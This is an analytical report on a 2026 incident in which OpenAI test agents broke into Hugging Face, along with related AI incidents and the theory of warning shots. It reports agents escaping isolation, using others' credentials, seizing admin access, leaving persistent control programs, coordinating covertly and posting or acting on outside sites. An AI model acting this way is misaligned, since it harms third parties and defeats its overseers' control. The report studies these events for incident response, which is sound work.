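The rating is "independently confirmed" because of METR and Redwood's work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and read transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 board messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

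The investigators had a narrow remit. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI had handled the incident or how far the security breach extended. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that no redaction was important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

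The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Hugging Face had also used AI to analyze its logs. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 because the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack data.

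A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. The criticism is fair about the investigation's scope, but on the questions they were allowed to ask, the investigators had much better evidence than outsiders had in any of the earlier attacks.

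"Without replication" is still only probable because no outsider has checked whether a model's weights left OpenAI. OpenAI reports no copying of weights, and nothing in METR's findings suggests any, but none of the seven questions covered that possibility.

### Whether it was a worm

The case for calling the intrusion a worm depends on what the agents left behind. They put a small control program on many of Hugging Face's servers, where it ran by itself, collected new instructions every few seconds and sent back the results. At OpenAI, they created accounts and started programs that would outlast any one agent. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts on 20 July alone.

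Later agents also benefited from earlier agents' work, without any person arranging it. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run, using a different model, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service, and used them to regain administrator access.

The oldest definition of a worm, Shoch and Hupp's "computation which lives on one or more machines", supports this argument because it reasonably describes hundreds of agents directing programs on 41 servers. The parts of Shoch and Hupp's worms also depended on communication, as the control programs did.

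Spafford's definition, though, requires a worm to send a fully working version of itself to other machines, and nothing in the July intrusion is known to have done so. The agents installed the control program on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI does not describe any copy of it installing another. The program was a remote-control tool that did nothing without instructions from an agent.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Activity on the board fell sharply, and the attack ended the next day when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. This is further evidence that the agents had not installed working copies of themselves at Hugging Face, because such copies could have carried on when the agents at OpenAI stopped.

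The growth in the number of attackers was not replication either, because OpenAI had launched every agent that joined. That includes the agents that reused old keys on 19 July, which had inherited their predecessors' work.

"Prompt worm" is a closer call because messages on the board did recruit agents, but the incident looks more like the work of an organisation. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. But a prompt worm makes each agent pass on the same instruction, whereas these agents wrote their own messages, divided up the work and sometimes refused it. Most of them also read a shared board instead of receiving text passed from one agent to the next.

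The agents came closest to spreading inside OpenAI, where they replaced a trusted software image in the package service with one they controlled. Any other test that loaded the image would have run their code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Even if one had, the agents would have spread a program rather than a model, and the program would have been a worm only if it then copied itself onwards.

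The evidence therefore supports "autonomous intrusion without replication". "Rogue deployment" also fits fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents with permission, but nobody there knew that hundreds of them were working together on other people's machines. The record should list the accounts, keys and programs the agents left behind in a separate entry on persistence, because responders have to remove these whether or not the event was a worm.

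Two findings would change the label. If investigators discovered that the control program had installed itself on further servers, the event would also count as a conventional worm. If they found the internal model running outside OpenAI, and its agents had put it there, the event would count as model self-replication.

### Whether the model was "Critical"

OpenAI has a scale of its own, but it grades what models can do and not what happened in an event. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards while it is still in development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level in cybersecurity:

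- **Exploits.** Without human help, the model can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **Strategy.** The model can devise new ways to attack hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several people who thought the July attack met this standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met it. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed based on a plain reading of the standard, but thought this could be disputed. "All severity levels" might require the model to find, for example, an unknown flaw that gives deep control of an operating system.

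OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On 28 July the company said it would take the matter to its safety committees under the framework once its review was complete. On 7 August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High", the level below Critical, and could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report on 26 August, it gave no rating for the internal model that had carried out most of the attack.

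The exploit condition is hard to apply to the July attack. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, but mainly in one package service and in Hugging Face's data processing, which is fewer than the "many" critical systems the condition requires. On 19 July they also took control of the operating system of an underlying machine at OpenAI, but they used a flaw that was already public, so this does not resolve Johnson's doubt.

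The strategy condition fits much better, and on the published evidence the internal model probably met it. Nobody gave the agents even the general goal of attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Neither the number of agents nor their partial reliance on credentials that other people had left exposed is a good reason for a lower rating. The framework rates a model, and METR thinks the hundreds of agents reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have, but anyone with enough computing power can launch that many. Real attackers also use exposed credentials all the time.

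A Critical rating would have changed little for that model. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July anyway. The rating matters more as a precedent for the next model of similar ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company will revise the framework to better account for the environments in which models operate.

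A related dispute concerns the "High" level, which requires safeguards against misalignment when a company uses a model heavily inside its own systems. In February, OpenAI had argued that an earlier model did not need these safeguards because it could not work independently for long periods. Johnson pointed out that OpenAI could not make the same argument about agents that had attacked another company over several days.

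### The precursors and how OpenAI handled them

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to April. The table lists the main precursors and any response that OpenAI has described.

| Date | What agents did | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to the package service, the first known case | None reported |
| 8 May | Tried to get online to finish an apparently impossible spreadsheet task, and failed | None reported |
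| 12–13 May | Left notes asking other agents for a missing file, which grew into a message board | None reported |
| 26 May | Got online and created files and a small application on Hugging Face with other people's credentials | A team noticed board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the package service | None reported until 5 July |
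| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Security staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, causing an outage | Staff opened a security incident, made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July |

Agents had therefore written to Hugging Face without permission more than six weeks before the July break-in. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events were connected, and the May activity came from unrelated research. It is still a very close precursor, since both events involved the same outside platform and the same company's agents looking elsewhere for a missing file.

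The advice on 27 June is easier to understand given the test's purpose. Agents in a hacking test are likely to scan networks, so the alert could look like the test working as intended. But the responders had also found the message board, and the test's purpose did not explain why agents that were meant to be isolated were communicating with each other.

By early July, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the event as a break-in to one service and repaired it accordingly. Rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect, and agents were back online about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's data had begun.

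### A category that would have escalated the June alert

Most of the existing categories would not have led anyone to stop the run. The agents had caused no known harm outside OpenAI, so a harm-based definition would have excluded the alert. "AI hazard" would have fitted, but nobody is required to act on a hazard. The law would not have helped either. According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August that even the July intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

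"Cybersecurity incident" fits the June alert well, since the agents had broken security rules. But security teams usually respond to such an incident by finding the flaw, closing it and restoring the service, as OpenAI's team did in July. That response works against an intruder who has left, but less well when the operator is about to launch thousands more agents with the same tendencies.

The incident's grade on the proposed severity scale would have depended on who assigned it. The responders knew that the separation between agents had failed, but they may have believed that the barrier to the internet was intact. If so, they would have counted one remaining safeguard, which corresponds to a grade of 2. The team that had seen agents online in May could have told them that this barrier had also failed, which might have raised the grade to 3.

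The responders could have classified the incident as a boundary crossing, the kind of event Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask companies about. On 27 June they already had all the facts they needed to do so, and they would not have had to decide whether the agents were misaligned or whether hacking was normal in a hacking test.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. It conceded that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Its new protocol will set severity levels for signs of misalignment, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or test runs, and getting past another company's security controls. It will also specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarts might have mattered most, because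 the decision to resume testing on 7 July was the final chance to prevent the attack.

Among the earlier events, these triggers would have covered the failed attempt to get online on 8 May, the notes a few days later and the use of other people's credentials on Hugging Face. They would also have covered the June alert, on two separate grounds. It is unclear how many other events they would have covered. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model, it found unauthorised communication at a fairly constant rate throughout, while serious cases became more common. If every instance led to a pause, training might hardly progress, so a lot depends on where OpenAI draws the line between severity levels, which it has not published.

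Triggers are also useless if nobody sees the behaviour. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. According to OpenAI, the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them. But the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so a test on the July transcripts doesn't show how well they would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

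## Whether a classified event is recognised as a warning

People can describe an event accurately and still do nothing about it. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were using an unapproved message board, and they let the test continue. Reports of AI systems hacking real organisations had been public since November 2025, but most officials reacted only after the July intrusion. Researchers disagree about whether any event could be clear enough to make people act, and about why the July intrusion drew a response when earlier events had not.

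### Whether AI could have a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event will ever end disagreement about whether a warning has occurred. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it.

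Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate to act on signs of danger because they are afraid of looking foolish. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky expects AI to give only signs like smoke, which are "always going to be arguable", even for experts. In 1901, for example, two years before the Wrights flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away.

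That essay is about how people will know that human-level AI is close, not whether an incident will alarm them. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people widely agreed on what that would mean. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, but people did not widely agree on what it meant.

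Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence builds up and a few individuals risk embarrassment by speaking early, a process that social pressure slows but does not stop.

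The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better. Legislators and companies responded even though not everyone believed the danger was real. Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would be open to dispute, since people disputed even the July intrusion.

Grace also suggests that an alarm helps by giving cautious people something objective to point to. A written trigger can do the same for a security team. A responder who pauses a test because an agent crossed a listed boundary doesn't have to convince colleagues that the situation feels dangerous.

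### Which events people expect to be convincing

Writers on AI safety forums have tried to work out which events would change people's minds. A common candidate is a developer catching a model defeating security measures to copy out its own weights. A study that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock helped to run asked sceptics about a closely related finding. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 percent, and said they would raise it to about 1 percent if evaluators found an AI that could replicate by itself and avoid shutdown. That is a tenfold increase, but many people would still not act on a 1 percent risk. Evaluators might also find evidence of one ability without the other. Palisade's chain of four machines, for example, showed much of the ability to replicate but provided no evidence about avoiding shutdown.

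Other forum work lists conditions for a successful warning. The event has to come early enough, happen suddenly, make a strong impression, surprise people and be traceable to AI. It also has to turn people against risky AI development rather than make them demand more AI for defence, and somebody needs to have a policy ready. Such lists make success look unlikely partly because they are long. If seven conditions each held 70 percent of the time, independently, all seven would hold only about 8 percent of the time. But the conditions tend to occur together, since an event that surprises people usually makes a strong impression too.

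Because of the condition about AI, some policy analysts single out "clean" warning shots, in which AI is clearly central. If somebody used a chatbot to help create a virus, investigators might never prove the chatbot's role, given that scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. The July intrusion was unusually clean because there was no human attacker to blame.

Some commentators in October 2026 blamed AI without waiting for evidence, so the claim that only unambiguous events will count as warnings goes too far.

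### Why a near miss can make people less careful

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from failures because they count near misses as successes. They asked business students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had launched a spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings:

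- The mission succeeded without any trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be at a helpful angle.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was at the wrong angle, and the spacecraft was lost.

The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and judged the manager who lost the spacecraft more harshly.

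A calculation with invented numbers shows what they should have concluded about the flaw. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be minor, causing a problem on 10 percent of missions, or serious, causing one on 60 percent. Suppose also that half of all problems destroy the spacecraft in either case.

| Outcome | Chance if minor | Chance if serious | Updated chance that the flaw is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
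| No problem | 90% | 40% | 31% |
| Problem, spacecraft survives | 5% | 30% | 86% |
| Problem, spacecraft lost | 5% | 30% | 86% |

A near miss is as strong a sign of a serious flaw as a loss, because only luck separates them. A trouble-free mission is mildly reassuring, so people who treat a near miss as a success lower their estimate of the chance of a serious flaw when they should raise it.

Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin then studied natural hazards. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. In a 2012 paper, whose abstract Schneier (2015) reprinted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the three researchers showed that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. They tested this with hurricane evacuations,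 Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that were avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People tend to see a near miss that did no harm as resilient unless somebody points out the harm it could have done. Dillon thinks the difference comes from how bad people imagine the consequences would be, not from a new estimate of how likely they are, so repeating the statistics may not help.

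These were mostly hypothetical choices by people with nothing at stake, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Security staff also see many more near misses than homeowners do, which could make them better at judging such events or more used to ignoring them.

The same AI incident can easily be described as a safeguard working or as a near miss. When an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during a UK AISI test, the project's maintainers refused it. It is accurate to say that human review worked, and also that the agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainers and failed only because they held out. Someone who read the first description might leave the test as it was, while someone who read the second might cut off the test's internet access, as UK AISI did.

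AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* distinguishes good prevention from "dumb luck", but often both play a part. An incident record should therefore state which safeguard stopped the event, how many others were left and what would have happened without them. Companies can also prompt their staff to examine near misses more critically. In three studies, brief messages stressing accountability, the project's importance or caution about risk had this effect on MBA students and NASA managers.

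### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal it in. Engineers had first seen gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the decisions made before the launch. The original design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, engineers investigated it, calculated that the seal would still hold and classified the risk as acceptable. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and extended the limit. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

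Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that each decision looked reasonable to those who made it. The usual story had been that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Her finding is more worrying, because stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have helped. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

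In the discussion, the engineers looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. A collection of AI incidents that leaves out uneventful runs can hide a pattern in the same way.

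OpenAI's record from April to July 2026 partly resembles this. Agents repeatedly used the package service in ways nobody had approved, and staff repaired the damage and resumed testing. But unlike Vaughan's engineers, who knew the history of the O-rings, the leaders who handled OpenAI's outage in July did not know about the message board. Vaughan's term for this is "structural secrecy", which means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing what others know. A record that every team can search would reduce this problem more than a new safety rule would.

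Vaughan started from a disaster and worked backwards, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. NASA also accepted faults that never hurt anyone. A team can't stop for every known fault, but it can keep a record of the original limit and compare each new event with both that limit and the last event it accepted.

Even a disaster may serve as a warning to only part of an organisation. According to NASA (2013), the human spaceflight programme refocused on safety for some years after *Challenger*, and the pressure to cut costs moved to robotic spacecraft.

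### What people noticed from November 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic's November 2025 report on the GTG-1002 spying campaign received front-page coverage. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the urgency was gone within a month, and the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a sandbox, reached the internet and posted on public web pages. A tester had asked the model to break out but had not asked it to post anything. The account was deep in a 244-page document, and few people discussed it.

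Officials had reacted to how well AI models could hack, but hardly at all to what a model had done against its developer's wishes. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, describe a June executive order that aimed to protect federal networks from AI-powered attacks and invited companies to submit models for testing before release. Later that week, the government put temporary export controls on Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* therefore understates how much Washington had noticed before July.

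The reaction to the July intrusion was much broader. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called it "clear evidence" that society doesn't know how to make such agents fully safe. Representative Greg Casar demanded mandatory testing and disclosure of security incidents. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and told OpenAI to preserve its data.

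By September some specialists were disputing the alarm. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) reports that experts think testing and familiar security measures can largely control these risks. Alarm rose again in October, this time mainly about criminals using AI, and in early December Reuters reported that security companies were turning victims away.

### Why July was different

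There are four common explanations for why the July intrusion was recognised as a warning: it was more severe than earlier events, it was newer, it made a better story, or the company responsible called it serious. The earlier events provide a rough test of these explanations.

| Event | Known damage | Who announced it | Official response in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | A handful of successful intrusions | Anthropic, in a separate report | One shared hearing |
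| Mexican breaches, early 2026 | Hundreds of millions of records stolen | Security companies | Little |
| Mythos Preview's escape, April 2026 | None reported | Anthropic, in a 244-page document | Little about the escape |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | One victim's records encrypted and databases deleted | Sysdig | Little |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 41 servers entered, four private repositories copied | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Letters and a bill |

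Severity explains the least about which events are recognised as warnings. The Mexican breaches did far more damage but drew less attention, though possibly because American officials care less about Mexican victims.

The classification is better at showing what was new about an event. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the July intrusion was new, since models had already escaped, hacked and acted without close direction. But nobody had previously reported agents choosing and breaking into an uninvolved company during a test. A separate entry for who chose the target records this difference, and most incident databases lack one.

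The story explanation is hard to test. A model breaking out of its sandbox and announcing it on the web is also a good story, yet hardly anyone repeated it. A supporter could reply that the story was badly told, but if that reply is allowed, the explanation fits any result.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* favours the last explanation, that companies with authority made a point of saying the event mattered. The dates offer some support. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but the lawmakers' demands came after OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, although the damage had not changed. GTG-1002 counts against this explanation, because Anthropic reported it prominently and the response still faded. A company's statements can also provoke distrust. Kahn and Forlini note that "our model is so powerful it hacked a company" is partly a boast, and the security researcher Jake Williams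 called Altman's description of the test system as "highly isolated" either a cop-out or a marketing strategy.

OpenAI's admission also gave officials someone to hold responsible. The earlier attacks led back to a foreign state or an unidentified hacker, whereas OpenAI was an American company that Congress could question. This would explain why the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" the model without "reasonable controls or oversight". The build-up of events probably mattered as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not prompt regulation by itself, but that it came only a few months after Mythos.

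Five events are too few to separate the effects of at least six possible explanations, but they are enough to reject severity as the main cause of recognition. They also suggest that anyone who wants a serious event noticed should identify who was responsible for the system as well as what it did.

### Old events found under a new category

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched records it already had and found three cases in which its models had broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Apparently nobody had searched all of those records before for agents that had reached somebody else's systems.

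In the autumn, Anthropic found that Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It described these actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

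This is fairly good evidence that a new category can help people find old events. A search for harm would probably have missed a false tip in a spam folder, because the tip does no obvious damage, but a search for unauthorised actions on outside systems could find it.

Public pressure is a plausible rival explanation. After 21 July, every AI company could expect journalists to ask whether its models had done the same thing, and a company caught hiding a similar case would have looked worse than one that disclosed it. Meta announced its own case on 6 August. The official letters came after Anthropic's first search, so they can't have prompted it, but the press coverage could have.

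METR's work helps to separate the two explanations because it came before the outcry. In May, METR published 44 incidents it had found by looking for agents that acted clearly against the user's intention. A category was therefore enough to find cases, including many that Anthropic had recorded in its own documents, but not to get every company to search all its records or to make the public pay attention. Most likely, pressure gave Anthropic a reason to search and publish, while the category determined what it could find. If pressure is part of the cause, searches may stop when news coverage fades, which is a reason to require them on a schedule.

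Companies can also misclassify what they find. In October Anthropic told Axios that a Claude model had got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The state then said Anthropic had confirmed that the model had used a public data site and that there had been no bypass (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). Under public pressure, a company may be too quick to classify an ordinary event as alarming.

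The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models themselves and check the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts first.

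### How broad a warning rule should be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents cause 1,000 unusual events in a year and that 10 of them are true precursors. A broad rule flags 90 percent of the precursors and 20 percent of the other 990 events. A narrow rule flags 50 percent of the precursors and 1 percent of the others.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors caught | 9 | 5 |
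| Precursors missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 198 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 33% |

The broad rule catches four more precursors and produces about 188 more false alarms, or 47 for each extra precursor. It is the better rule if missing a precursor does more than 47 times as much harm as a false alarm.

In the earlier illustrative figures, a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed precursor does 50. The broad rule is then slightly better, with 198 + 50 = 248 units of harm against 10 + 250 = 260 for the narrow rule. But if 45 of the 50 units fall on other companies, a team that counts only harm to itself gets 203 for the broad rule and 35 for the narrow one. The team would choose the narrow rule, even though the broad one does less harm overall.

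The answer also depends on how common precursors are. If only one event in 1,000 were a precursor, the broad rule would produce about 475 extra false alarms for each extra precursor caught.

A broad rule makes sense when the response takes little effort. If each alert leads to a 15-minute review, 207 alerts a year take about 52 hours. A narrow rule is better for responses that are disruptive or hard to repeat, such as shutting down a service that hospitals use or warning the public.

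A company can combine the two by reviewing everything the broad rule flags and pausing only for those events that reviewers confirm. If reviewers confirmed eight of the nine precursors and dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms, the company would pause about 18 times. The review is the weak point, and it is where OpenAI went wrong with its June alert. Reviewers therefore need fixed questions, such as whether an agent crossed a boundary, because a familiar kind of event won't strike them as dangerous.

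Evidence from hurricanes mildly eases the common worry that false alarms will make people ignore the next warning. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions, according to research that Dillon describes. But one false alarm is very different from 198, and a security team that gets several a week may well stop reading them carefully.

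A real company cannot fill in this table completely. It can count its alerts and false alarms, but it learns about a missed precursor only if something worse follows or somebody searches the old records.

### PromptLock and "Black October"

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used an open-weight model to write the scripts that searched for files and encrypted them. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and thought it was probably a proof of concept, but many headlines left that out. Days later, researchers at New York University said they had built PromptLock for a study and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing.

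ESET's label correctly described how the program worked, and ESET kept its claim that the program was the first of its kind. Readers were mistaken about the setting. In a record with separate fields, only the setting would have needed to change, from "unknown" to "demonstration".

"Black October" is a harder case because the label covered real attacks. According to The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026), people on technology forums used it for a run of software flaws and breaches, and one Reddit user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity. The main flaws were two that researchers had found with the help of AI in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Lake's article also applies the label to human error, AI agents acting without permission and criminals using AI. The Daily Dot's list even includes the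 compromise of a backup program's update servers between April and July.

Bored Panda's *AI Agent Swarms Are Hacking "Half The Internet" In "Black October" Phenomenon* shows how easily a headline can present a software flaw as an attack. On 21 October, CISA said it had not yet seen anybody exploit the PHP flaws. Five days later it added them to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Under CISA's rule, agencies had a deadline without anyone having to judge how alarming the month's events were.

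Some of the alarm was justified. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported large increases in incidents in October. Incidents rose by 72 percent at Kroll and 27 percent at Booz Allen Hamilton compared with a year earlier, and tripled at Sygnia, which turned away as many victims in one day as it had from January to June. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase, and Rapid7, whose total rose by 41 percent, found that the number of severe incidents stayed level.

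These figures don't show how many of the attacks used AI. Some may also overstate the rise in breaches, because they count requests for help. A victim that one firm turns away will call another and may be counted twice, and news of a flaw in most of the world's websites will lead many companies that haven't been breached to ask for a check. The sensible conclusion is that attacks increased substantially, at least at the less severe end, and that AI probably contributed. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) advised readers on 23 October to do some basic preparation, improve their security and not panic, and that advice has held up well.

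### Whether vivid labels distort policy

In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) objects that alarming labels lead to bad decisions. They combine different threats into one that looks larger and is harder to act on, since the remedy for a deepfake does not fix an unpatched server. They also encourage people to blame AI without evidence. After hackers attacked supermarket refrigeration systems in France on 11 October, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that agents may have been involved. The Wikipedia article he linked to did not mention agents, and experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Regulating AI models would not have secured those devices.

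Calling an AI "rogue" can also divert attention from its owner. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, told Lake that treating an AI as an autonomous being is "insane" and that companies should face criminal liability when their AI systems hack.

Dull labels have a poor record of getting events recognised as warnings. A public document accurately described Mythos Preview's escape three months before the July intrusion, and almost nobody acted on it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that capability graphs seldom move decision makers, and that people who want a warning to succeed have to present it well. A vivid account doesn't necessarily protect the owner either, as the attorneys general's letter to OpenAI showed.

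Lawson's strongest examples concern vagueness and unsupported claims more than vividness. "OpenAI's agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack" is vivid, and investigators have confirmed every part of it. "Black October" doesn't identify an attacker, a method or a victim, so nobody can check it or work out what to do about it. But even an accurate headline can mislead by omission. Lake reports that an OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own. The tokens were on a test network and had little real value, but a headline that left this out would make the incident sound like theft. Anyone publicising an incident should therefore give its setting and severity alongside the vivid part.
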